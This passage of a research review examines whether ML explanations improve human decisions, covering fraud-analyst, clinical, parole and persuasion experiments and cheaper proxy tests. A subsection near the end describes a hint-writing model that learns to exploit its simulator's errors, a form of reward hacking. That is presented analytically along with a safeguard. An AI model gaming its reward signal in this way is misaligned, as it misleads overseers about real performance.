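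- *Chance.* With the share of fraud set at 15% for both studies, explanations changed accuracy relative to the score by about +7 points in the first and 0 in the second. The margin of error on that difference is about 8 points, so the studies may not disagree about explanations at all. For the score, the effects are −5 and +6 points, a difference at the edge of what chance could produce.

The recalculation can separate the effects of the fraud rate and the cost measure on the calculated results. It can't separate the effects of the new conditions on the analysts' behaviour, because all the conditions changed at once. To do that, a researcher would have to vary one condition at a time, for example by giving the same analysts some batches with 15% fraud and others with 50%, in random order and with the same options for each decision.

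*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* makes a stronger claim about experimental design in its published version than in its preprint, first released in 2022. The preprint's abstract says that shortcomings in earlier realistic studies had led to "limited conclusions". The published abstract says that such shortcomings generally lead researchers to overestimate how useful the methods are. The comparison with the first study better supports the preprint's wording, because it is a single case and the flawed design also made the model's score look harmful.

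### Three people, a fixed order and wide margins

Both studies used the same three analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues say these were all the analysts available for this work, so the sample is complete for this retailer. They also checked the decision times with a regression that allowed for differences between analysts and between order values, and decisions were still slower with SHAP and TreeInterpreter. This rules out one slow analyst as the cause, but it doesn't show how analysts elsewhere would respond, and three people who have worked together may share habits.

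The order of the conditions is a more serious problem. All three analysts began with data alone, then saw the score, and then went through the explanation conditions, with SHAP first and the shams last. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the information from anything else that changed over time, such as practice, boredom or a growing sense of how rare fraud was. There are signs of such a drift, since the share of orders approved rose from 72% with data alone to 81% with the score and 86% with the shams, while the share of fraud caught fell. The analysts may have become more lenient because of the explanations or simply because they had been reviewing for weeks. They also received no feedback on their performance during the experiment, although they do at work, so they had little opportunity to learn which explanations to trust.

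A non-significant result also does not show that there was no effect. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, reanalysed the second study's data and published 90% confidence intervals for PDR of 6.8 to 11.2% for the score alone and 7.8 to 11.6% for SHAP. These imply that adding SHAP could have lowered PDR by as much as 2.4 percentage points or raised it by as much as 3.4. Since the analysts lost about 9% with the score alone, a reduction of 2.4 points would save the retailer about a quarter of its losses. The experiment cannot exclude a benefit of that size or a somewhat larger harm.

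Martin and colleagues also calculated what the model would have lost by deciding alone. Each condition used different orders so that the analysts would not see any order twice, and some sets were harder than others.

| Condition | PDR of the model alone | PDR of the analysts | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 13.3% | 9.2% | 4.1 |
| With SHAP | 10.9% | 9.7% | 1.2 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 10.0% | 0.2 |
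| With LIME | 16.4% | 11.6% | 4.8 |

The analysts' figure for the score differs slightly from the 8.9% in the original paper, perhaps because the two teams prepared the data differently. LIME has the worst result when judged by the analysts' losses alone, but the best when judged by how much they improved on the model. That improvement isn't good evidence for LIME, since the interval for the model's own loss on those orders runs from 9.9% to 22.6%. But because the two comparisons disagree, PDR in this experiment isn't a sound basis for ranking the three methods. Showing the same orders in several conditions, with different analysts seeing each version, would remove the problem, though it would require more than three analysts or fewer conditions.

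In a larger study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), professional analysts reviewed real financial transactions with several versions of SHAP-type scores, all shown in the same display. As in the earlier research, the explanations increased the analysts' confidence, but none of the versions improved their performance. Jesus took part in all three studies, so no team unconnected to the first study has yet repeated the test.

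## How often decisions are measured, and what the results show

The fraud studies are unusual because they tested explanations on professionals doing tasks that closely resembled their own work. Published estimates of the share of explainable AI papers that include any test with people range from 0.7% to 22%, depending on which papers are counted, and only some of those tests measure decisions.

### Papers that test explanations with people

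*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews 361 papers on AI explanations from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, found by searching titles for words such as "explain" and "interpretable". Of the 312 that introduced a new explanation method, a third offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable, while 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% tested the method with people. The share with a quantitative evaluation rose slightly over the period, which includes the first three years after Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed their levels, but the share with a user study stayed at about 20%.

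Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched much more widely and found a much lower figure. They collected 18,254 papers and preprints from the Scopus database whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable, interpretable, understandable or transparent AI. They then searched those titles and abstracts for a word for a person followed directly by a word for a test, such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They read the 253 papers that matched and found that 128 had tested an explanation with people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

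The search terms almost certainly make this an undercount. They did not include "user study" or "participants", so a paper whose abstract reported "a user study with 200 participants" would have counted as untested unless the abstract also contained a listed phrase. The total is also very broad, since it includes papers that only apply an existing method or discuss the subject in general. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would only raise the share to 7%. An error that large is quite possible, since Nauta and colleagues, who read the papers instead of relying on abstracts, found a share about thirty times as high. Their 22% is the better estimate for new methods at leading conferences up to 2020. Neither survey gives a reliable figure for the whole field today.

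Suh and colleagues read the 128 papers and found problems that may matter more than the headline percentage. Many of the tests consisted of questions such as "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Others asked people to choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. Thirteen papers did not say how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts.

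Nauta and colleagues collect several arguments from the literature for evaluating explanations without people, including that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations, and that software can generate thousands of variants of an explanation far faster than anyone could test them. Suh and colleagues accept that a scientist who uses explanations to make a discovery can check the discovery itself. These are good reasons to test faithfulness separately, but they do not support a claim that an explanation is useful to a doctor or a loan officer.

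### Papers that measure decisions

Rong and colleagues surveyed 97 papers that tested explanations with people, drawn from five years of nine machine learning and human-computer interaction conferences. Thirty-one of the papers measured trust, and only 20 measured how well people performed with the AI's help. The performance category is broad, as it includes both winning percentages in chess and the time taken to finish a task. Because all 97 papers tested explanations with people, the survey cannot show how common such tests are.

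If a fifth of the user studies that Nauta and colleagues found also measured people's performance, between 4 and 5% of new explanation methods would have been tested this way. The true share may be lower, because human-computer interaction conferences probably attract more decision experiments than the conferences where most new methods appear.

A similarly small number of papers involved the intended users. According to Nauta and colleagues, 23% of the user studies tested domain experts in a real application, which works out to about 16 of the 312 papers. But a test with experts does not necessarily measure decisions, since researchers can ask them for ratings instead.

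Researchers at a 2025 seminar reviewed an existing taxonomy of evaluation criteria and found that it omitted how well people and AI perform as a team (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*). One speaker had found nearly 250 properties proposed for evaluating explainable AI across 160 publications. Another observed that the field has few replications.

Rong and colleagues list nine papers in which at least one type of explanation improved people's performance compared with a group that saw no explanation, and three in which at least one type did not. One paper is in both groups. These results look encouraging, but the tally counts significant results regardless of their size or quality. It includes the hotel-review experiment, in which heatmaps helped mainly by making people follow a more accurate AI, and the food-plate experiment, in which the model-only group had 19 members.

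### Pooled results

A meta-analysis goes further than a tally by combining effect sizes. The best-known one on people working with AI is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Many experiments had several conditions, so the 106 experiments yielded 370 effect sizes.

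The common unit is *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On this scale, people with AI scored on average 0.64 higher than people alone, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

Adding an explanation made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to pay less attention to explanations and more to the type of task and how people and AI divide it. The suggestion about explanations goes further than the evidence allows. The analysis compared effect sizes from all conditions with explanations to effect sizes from all conditions without them, and many of these came from different experiments on different tasks. It did not calculate the difference between the explanation group and the model-only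 group within each experiment.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading that can be. Suppose there are two tasks. On the first, AI improves people's scores by 0.7 without explanations and by 0.8 with them. On the second, it improves them by 0.2 without explanations and by 0.3 with them. Explanations therefore add 0.1 on both tasks. But suppose researchers mostly test explanations on the second task, so that it supplies 80% of the conditions with explanations and only 20% of those without. The averages are then:

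- with explanations: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40
- without explanations: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

Explanations would seem harmful even though they helped on both tasks. The bias could just as easily go the other way, so the lack of an effect in the meta-analysis is weak evidence either way. Vaccaro and colleagues also suspect that the effect of explanations depends on the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

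A smaller 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and others made the more direct comparison. It found that people did better with an AI's predictions and explanations than with no AI, but no better than with the predictions alone. This agrees with most of the experiments described in earlier sections.

The newest pooled result is more favourable to explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and screen studies and extract their data, repeating the process as new papers appear. The analysis covers only generative AI, such as chatbots, and excludes experiments with simple predictive models.

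| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Conditions with explanations | No significant difference | Larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002) |

The figure of −0.35 rests on only 171 effect sizes, because few of the newer experiments tested the AI alone.

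The result for explanations could reflect a real change, because a chatbot's explanation can contain facts or arguments that the reader did not know, whereas LIME's highlighted words come entirely from the input and the model. But the comparison is again between different experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory. It also measures gains over people working alone. In the decision tasks, the AI was usually better than the people, so an explanation that simply persuaded them to follow the AI more often would increase that gain, as happened with the hotel reviews. Ruling this out requires a condition in which the model decides alone.

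### Doctors and other hospital staff

Papers on explainable AI most often use medicine to justify their work, and an early experiment with anaesthesiologists seemed to support this. *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2018) describes a system trained on the minute-by-minute records of over 50,000 operations. It predicted whether a patient's blood oxygen would soon fall too low, and showed which features of the patient and the operation raised or lowered the risk. Anaesthesiologists reviewing recorded operations predicted these events better with the system's help. The researchers estimated that doctors who currently anticipate 15% of the events could anticipate 30% with it.

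That would be a valuable improvement, but the explanations may not have contributed to it. The doctors saw either the patient's data alone or the data with both the risk score and its explanation. No group saw the score without the explanation, so the experiment would have given the same result if the score alone were enough to raise the share to 30%.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) included the missing group. Its participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

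Each clinician judged two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One bias made the model overestimate the probability of pneumonia in older patients. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to also see heatmaps on the X-rays. When the model was biased, the heatmaps could show that it was relying on something irrelevant to the diagnosis.

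Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with the model's help.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 | +1.5 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 | +2.3 |

(The last difference is 2.3 and not 2.2 because of rounding.)

The heatmaps did not significantly protect the clinicians from the biased model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps might have done slight harm or prevented well over half of the damage. With the standard model, the heatmaps added 1.5 points, but the reported intervals imply a margin of error of about 3 points. The experiment therefore does not prove that the heatmaps help, but it does not rule out a benefit large enough to matter in a hospital.

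What it does establish is that a biased model can do much more harm than a good one does good. On these averages, a model without heatmaps would stop being useful overall once more than about 20% of its predictions were biased:

2.9 × 0.80 ≈ 11.3 × 0.20.

With heatmaps, the limit would be about 33%. The difference would be worth having if it is real, but a hospital would gain far more by finding the bias before installing the model.

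An experiment with 457 clinicians is unusually large. Rong and colleagues mention studies with 14 medical professionals and five radiologists, and cite a review of research on expertise in which most studies had five to ten experts.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of more typical size. Twelve ward managers or their assistants and four nurses at a hospital used a program that suggested changes to a shift plan. One version gave only the suggestions, such as giving a certain nurse the day off, while the other added a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Everyone used both versions and could accept or decline six suggestions in each.

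On average, they accepted 4.44 suggestions without reasons and 4.50 with them (p = 0.73). Their confidence was also similar, at 5.69 and 5.75 on a seven-point scale. Eye-tracking glasses showed that, when reasons were given, the median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 19 to 24%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71 to 64%. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the plan by hand. That would be useful if the suggestions were good and risky if they were not. We can't tell which was the case, because although the experiment tested the intended users in their own hospital, it did not measure whether accepting a suggestion made the schedule better.

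### Persuasive explanations from a language model

Language models can make an explanation as persuasive as a developer wants. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an explanation's persuasiveness affects people's decisions. Half of the 320 online participants predicted from census data whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and the other half predicted whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o made the same predictions and was right about 70% of the time.

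A quarter of the participants saw only GPT-4o's prediction. The others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The text appeared word by word, partly to stop people from skipping it. Participants judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

Neither neutral nor persuasive explanations significantly changed people's accuracy (p = 0.44 across the four conditions), although the researchers had expected persuasion to reduce it. Participants followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone, and an exploratory analysis showed that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations also made people slower to decide, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared.

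A rough calculation shows why people can follow an AI more without a visible change in accuracy. Suppose an explanation makes them follow 5 percentage points more of the right predictions and 5 points more of the wrong ones. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, accuracy changes by

0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points.

Each condition had 80 people who answered 20 questions each, so chance alone gives the difference between two conditions a margin of error of about 3 points. The experiment would probably have missed a gain of 2 points. If the rate at which people followed predictions rose more for wrong predictions than for right ones, as it did in some conditions, the gain would be even smaller.

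Marusich and colleagues suggest that the effect of explanations may depend on the task. They cite an experiment by Leichtmann and others at a public art festival, in which explanations improved people's decisions about picking mushrooms.

### Warnings about bias in parole decisions

Explanations can also be designed to make decisions fairer. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 American volunteers decide whether to grant parole to people described in short criminal profiles. They adapted real records so that each racial group and each sex had the same criminal histories and the same rate of reoffending. Participants therefore had no statistical reason to treat the groups differently.

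Every participant made decisions without AI, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI was, against which group, and which features contributed to the bias. Both the AI and the charts were simulated. The recommendations were right half the time, so they contained no useful information about who would reoffend.

Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, but the gaps between groups narrowed. Participants' accuracy for African-American and white candidates differed by an average of 26.6 percentage points without AI, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 when the charts were added. The gaps between men and women shrank similarly. The program's usability score fell from 73 to 65 out of 100 when it included the charts.

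These results are weaker support for explanations than they appear, because the conditions also differed in length. Participants made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. With 8 candidates, 4 from each racial group, one extra mistake changes a participant's accuracy for that group by 25 percentage points, so large gaps between the groups are common even if the participant is fair. With 32 candidates, lucky and unlucky guesses average out, so chance produces smaller gaps.

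The last column of the table gives the average gap expected from chance alone for someone who is right 60% of the time regardless of race.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Observed gap | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 | 27 |
| Recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | 19 |
| Recommendation and chart | 32 | 11.1 | 14 |

Chance can explain the whole pattern. The gaps in accuracy are not evidence that the participants were biased or that the charts helped, though both may be true. Daish and colleagues write that they simulated the design beforehand and found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation.

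The same problem probably affects the paper's other favourable result. Among the candidates each participant refused parole, the average share who reoffended was 45% without AI, 53% with recommendations and 63% with charts. But half of all candidates reoffended, and participants were right 60% of the time without AI, so more than half of their combined refusals must have been right. The 45% average therefore suggests that small numbers distorted the individual scores, for example if a participant who refused nobody received a score of zero. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of decisions in each condition would settle the question.

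### What a near-zero average can hide

In most of these experiments, people were about as accurate with an explanation as with the prediction alone. One possible reason is that explanations have no effect. People may skip them, or the explanations may add little to what people already learn from a confidence score. The task may also leave little room for improvement, which the value framework of Guo and colleagues is designed to detect. If explanations had no effect anywhere, results would differ between experiments only by chance.

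Alternatively, explanations may change people's behaviour in ways that cancel out. If an explanation makes people follow *a* percentage points more of an AI's right predictions and *b* points more of its wrong ones, and the AI is right with probability *p*, then on yes-or-no questions

change in accuracy = *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*.

The result depends on the AI's accuracy as well as on how participants react to explanations. If *a* and *b* are both 5, participants' accuracy rises by 4 points with an AI that is right 90% of the time, stays the same with one that is right 50% of the time, and falls by 2 points with one that is right 30% of the time. The average effect over many experiments could therefore be close to zero even if participants reacted to explanations in the same way in all of them.

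The effects of explanations may also cancel out across users. Rong and colleagues describe an experiment by Paleja and others in which explanations improved novices' performance but worsened experts'. A study with equal numbers of both could find no average effect and miss a good reason to show explanations only to novices. In an experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, both groups benefited, but from different kinds of explanation.

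The experiments with beer reviews and LSAT questions show most clearly how the effects of explanations can cancel out across right and wrong recommendations. The language-model experiment suggests the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers had not planned that analysis. The clinicians did not show this pattern. Their accuracy was slightly higher with heatmaps for both the standard and the biased model, which is consistent with a small benefit or none.

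Existing meta-analyses don't show which of these patterns is most common. Vaccaro and colleagues compared people working with AI against whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI, and found that 97.7% of the variation in results reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. But that figure describes the effect of working with AI, not of adding an explanation. To measure the effect of explanations, a meta-analysis would need to calculate the difference between the explanation and model-only groups within each experiment, then report both the average and how widely the true differences vary. If the average were zero and the true effects followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, explanations would improve decisions by more than 0.2 standard deviations in about one application in six, and worsen them by more than that amount in another one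 in six.

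## Cheaper tests meant to predict decisions

Experiments that measure experts' decisions are slow and expensive. Chen and Talwalkar, who worked on the second fraud study, recall that the analysts could take part only periodically, taking time from their normal duties. Three analysts had to cover seven conditions. A developer with twenty candidate explanations cannot test them all this way, so researchers have looked for cheaper tests to choose the few worth showing to experts.

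For this purpose, a cheaper test doesn't need to predict how many decisions people will get right. It needs to rank explanations in the same order as people's decisions would, including for explanations and tasks that played no part in designing the test. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open in 2017 how to find such a test. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give a condition under which the ranking is safe. Suppose explanation A leads to better decisions than explanation B by a margin *d*, and the cheap test misjudges them by *e<sub>A</sub>* and *e<sub>B</sub>*. The order is certain to survive if

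|*e<sub>A</sub>* − *e<sub>B</sub>*| < *d*.

Similarly, two thermometers that read 3 and 5 degrees too high, one in each of two rooms, will still show which room is warmer if the rooms differ by more than 2 degrees.

The condition is hard to meet because the margins are usually small. In the experiment with hospital clinicians, heatmaps added 1.5 percentage points to accuracy when the model was sound. A proxy test whose errors differed by 2 points between heatmaps and predictions alone could have ranked the heatmaps lower.

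### Training a program to answer the user's question

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, replace the participants with a machine learning program. Their method, SimEvals, works as follows:

1. Define the question that users would have to answer, and generate many examples with known answers.
2. For each type of explanation, train a program on examples that contain what a participant would see, including the explanation.
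3. Measure the program's accuracy on new examples. High accuracy means that the explanation contains information that helps to answer the question.
4. Test the most promising explanations on people.

One of Chen and colleagues' questions was whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature increased. The examples came from many models, so the program could not memorise how one of them behaved. Another question was whether a model's training data contained a particular fault, in which a tenth of the high earners were listed with the average age, 38, instead of their real age. Chen and colleagues put each question to 80 online workers, 20 per condition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. GAM is a type of model that shows each feature's effect as a curve.

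| Shown | Would the output rise? Program | Would the output rise? People | Faulty data? Program | Faulty data? People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 | 100 | 67.4 |
| GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 | 100 | 64.4 |
| No explanation | 60.3 | 48.6 | 67.3 | 40.7 |

For both questions, the explanations that helped the program most also helped people most. LIME was best for the first question and much less useful for the second, which supports testing explanations on a specific question. With SHAP, the program detected the faulty data 63% of the time from a single case, 84% from 10 cases and almost always from 100, so the researchers showed participants 1,000 cases at once, as scatter plots.

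The program's results matched people's only where the differences were large. On the first question, the program's scores were slightly higher with SHAP than with GAM, and slightly higher with GAM than with no explanation, while people's scores were in the reverse order. None of the differences in people's scores was significant. Chen and colleagues warn against reading anything into small gaps between programs, but most decision experiments have found small gaps.

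A third comparison, on forward simulation, used the results of Hase and Bansal. Both the program and the students did best with LIME, second best with Anchor, and worst with no explanation. However, only the program received explanations for the cases it had to predict. LIME's weights add up to an approximation of the model's output, so the program may have reached 100% by getting the answer from the explanation.

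All three questions are about the model, and even a perfect reasoner can learn something new about an unfamiliar model from an explanation. But when the decision is about the world, the ideal reasoner that Guo and colleagues describe gains nothing from an ordinary explanation. A program with enough training data approaches that ideal, so SimEvals should tend to find little or no benefit from explanations on questions such as whether an order is fraudulent.

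In the one comparison that involved decisions, Martin and colleagues trained programs to do the fraud analysts' task with the same three explanation methods. Chen and Talwalkar report that the outcome agreed with the analysts' results, in which no explanation improved on the score alone. This is weak support for SimEvals, because a test inclined to find no benefit will agree with any experiment that finds none. A more informative test would be whether SimEvals can pick out an explanation that does improve decisions.

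A program also uses whatever information it receives, whereas people may skip an explanation they find tiring. Buçinca and colleagues suspected this happened in the food-plate experiment. Rong and colleagues conclude that simulated evaluation cannot yet replace people, and suggest building models of human thinking into the simulation.

### Matching summaries to news articles

Researchers can also save money by keeping human participants but giving them a simpler task. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) concerns people who assign reviewers to papers submitted to a scientific conference. Software gives each candidate reviewer an affinity score based on how similar the paper is to the candidate's publications. In a survey of people who do this work, 20% found the scores of little or no use.

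In the simplified task, participants read a short summary and had three minutes to decide which of three news articles it summarised. Each article had an affinity score. On the 4 easy questions, the highest-scoring article was always the right one. On the 12 hard questions, the articles covered similar events, and the highest-scoring article was right only a third of the time, no better than chance.

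The 271 online workers each belonged to one of five groups. The control group saw only the scores, so it was a model-only condition. The others also saw highlighting in the articles:

- SHAP highlighted the words that raised or lowered the affinity score.
- BERTSum, a summarising program, highlighted three key sentences.
- Two purpose-built tools found the sentences in each article that were most similar to each sentence of the summary, then marked matching phrases. One, called Co-occurrence, compared wording and the other, called Semantic, compared meaning.

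| Shown with the scores | Correct on hard questions | Seconds per hard question |
|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 46.6% | 41.7 |
| SHAP | 35.2% | faster than control |
| BERTSum | 36.7% | 48.9 |
| Semantic tool | 58.6% | 32.9 |

All the differences in accuracy from the control group were significant. The Co-occurrence tool also made people significantly more accurate, and faster. Yet most participants in every group said the highlights were helpful, including those whose accuracy had fallen.

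The SHAP result makes sense because SHAP was explaining the affinity score, which was no better than chance on the hard questions. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of that score would have pointed people to the wrong details. For example, one summary described a volcanic eruption in Chile, and the only detail that identified the right article was that rivers had risen. Both purpose-built tools highlighted that detail, but SHAP did not visibly highlight it.

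The same example shows why the result may not transfer to peer review. When more than one article fitted a summary, the researchers added a detail found only in the right one. A tool that looks up each sentence of the summary in each article is almost ideal for finding such a detail, but a reviewer's suitability for a paper rarely depends on one sentence in an earlier publication. Kim and colleagues call their task a first-pass test and did not test the tools with people who assign real reviewers. Chen and Talwalkar later said that more realistic tests were planned. Until someone runs them, it is unknown whether the simplified task ranks the tools in the same order as the real one would.

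### Explanations trained on simulated decisions

A simulator of people's decisions can be used to write explanations as well as to test them. Shu and colleagues did this in October 2026 for the task of telling whether a person or an AI wrote a short text. They collected 2,260 posts from the website Reddit, all older than ChatGPT, and had GPT-5.4 summarise each one and write a new post from the summary. They divided the resulting 4,520 texts into three parts, keeping each post and its AI version together:

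- 60% (2,712 texts) to build the simulator
- 25% (1,130 texts) to train a model to write explanations
- 15% (678 texts) for the final experiment with people.

The explanations were short lists of hints, such as "Look for em dashes", without a verdict. In the first part of the data, three leading language models wrote the hints, and 2,452 volunteers used them to make 21,263 decisions. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.

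#### The simulator

The simulator estimates the probability that a reader will answer "AI" after seeing a given text and set of hints. Qwen 3.6, an open language model, converts both into a list of 5,120 numbers. Five small neural networks each calculate a probability from this list, and the simulator averages them. Only the small networks learn from the volunteers' decisions, because there were too few decisions to retrain the whole language model safely.

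The researchers tested the simulator on the fifth of the texts they had kept out of its training. Its log loss, a penalty that grows when a forecast is confident and wrong, was 0.57. A version given only the text scored 0.67, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.69. The hints therefore contained most of what made readers predictable. When two sets of hints for the same text led to different accuracy, the simulator picked the better set 64.1% of the time, counting ties as half right, and 72.4% of the time when the accuracies differed by at least 25 percentage points. Each set's accuracy was measured on only about four decisions, so one set often appeared better just by chance, and even a perfect simulator would have scored well below 100%.

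A cheap substitute needs to pass this kind of ranking test, but this one covered only hints from the same three models that had supplied the training data.

#### Training the writer

A copy of Qwen 3.6 then learned to write hints. It wrote eight sets of hints for each text, and the simulator estimated the probability *q* that a reader of each set would answer correctly. The reward was log *q*, minus small penalties for length and for drifting too far from the original model's style. Because of the logarithm, the same gain in *q* raises the reward more when *q* is low. Raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.41 to the reward, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 adds only 0.13.

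In the final experiment, 1,277 new participants made 14,789 decisions. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct answers, adjusted for differences between participants and texts.

| Hints shown | Participants | All texts | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 50.2 | 45.4 | 55.0 |
| From the untrained model | 60 | 51.2 | 42.4 | 59.9 |
| The same, prompted with good and bad examples | 38 | 53.1 | 42.6 | 63.3 |
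| Trained on readers' preferences | 97 | 54.0 | 44.9 | 62.9 |
| Trained to classify the text itself | 326 | 54.7 | 48.2 | 61.1 |
| Trained on a language model's decisions | 350 | 55.2 | 48.3 | 61.9 |
| Trained on people's decisions | 325 | 63.8 | 60.8 | 66.7 |

Training on people's decisions raised accuracy by 13.6 points over the text alone and by 8.6 points over the next best method. Training on preferences made the hints more popular, with readers choosing them over the original ones 62% of the time, but it improved accuracy much less. Trained hints also helped in a second task, where participants identified the party of a speaker in the US Congress. They were right 61.7% of the time with trained hints and 50.7% without hints.

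Participants received their condition at random, but the conditions did not all run at the same time, which weakens the comparison between them. A more basic gap is that no group saw the AI's verdict alone. Of the hints for AI-written texts, 81% pointed to features that people associate with AI, such as balanced sentences, compared with less than 40% for the other methods. The trained writer may therefore have been hinting at a verdict of its own. A version of the same model that the researchers trained to classify texts was right 85.6% of the time. Readers who adopted that model's bare verdict on 39% of the texts and guessed on the rest would score

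0.39 × 85.6 + 0.61 × 50 = 63.9%,

about the same as with the best hints. In the hotel-review experiment, the bare answer of a similarly accurate AI brought people to 61.9%. The hints may add something to a verdict, but testing that would require the missing group.

#### When the writer exploits the simulator

Training rewards whatever the simulator scores highly, even when the score is wrong. Suppose the few volunteers who saw a hint about semicolons all happened to answer correctly. The simulator would overrate such hints, and the writer would learn to mention semicolons everywhere.

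Even simple selection has this effect. If eight sets of hints each lead 55% of readers to the right answer, and a simulator's estimates have a standard deviation of 5 points around that value, the highest of the eight estimates will average about 62%. Training repeats this selection many times and can also lead the writer to kinds of hints for which the simulator has no human data.

The results show signs of this. The simulator predicted that participants would make 71.2% of decisions correctly with the hints trained against it, but they made 63.7% correctly. Of the other three methods for which Shu and colleagues report predictions, it was exactly right for one and 3 and 6 points too low for the other two. It correctly identified the best method, but predicted a lead of 16 points over the next best, almost twice the real one. Longer training without new human data could widen this gap. One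 safeguard is to collect human decisions on the newly trained hints, update the simulator and train again.

This approach is cheap only once the simulator exists. The researchers needed more than 21,000 decisions to build the first one and another 11,615 for the political speeches. They could then score any number of new hints without recruiting anyone, but they still needed people to test the final ones.

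### Language models in place of participants

Chatbots might make even the initial decisions unnecessary. *ConSim* (2025) uses them in place of people for forward simulation, as an approximation that can help identify which human studies are worth running. But when Shu and colleagues had Qwen act as a reader, it judged 76.4% of the texts correctly, while people given the same hints judged 51.3% correctly. They suspect that Qwen could already recognise AI writing without the hints. A simulator trained on Qwen's decisions predicted Qwen very well, with a log loss of 0.15, but human readers given hints trained on that simulator judged only 55.2% of the texts correctly.

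In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) found a similar problem with a task without explanations. In the original experiment, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The published results break down their reliance by five subject areas and three levels of certainty in the AI's wording. People relied on 83 to 90% of confidently worded answers and 6 to 15% of hesitant ones.

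The best language model that Wang and Hu tried was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. One small model looked up every answer. For differences between subjects, the best model's average error was 8.3 points. Assuming that the subject made no difference gave an error of only 4.6 points, and repeating the study with 50 new people would give an error of about 3.5. Another model, with much larger errors in its rates, still ranked the 15 combinations almost as people had, with a correlation of 0.87. This is expected from the condition on errors, because the gaps between confident and hesitant answers are enormous and those between subjects are small. All the models were open and had at most 72 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better.

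Kenny and colleagues report the most favourable results. They tested 14 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on adapted versions of five published experiments on explanations, and compared the models' rankings with people's. The average correlation was 0.65, and each model's average was positive.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because three of the five experiments had only three conditions. Three conditions can be ranked in six orders. One matches the human order and gives a correlation of 1, and two others swap one neighbouring pair and give 0.5, so a model that ranked the conditions at random would score 0.5 or more half the time in those experiments.

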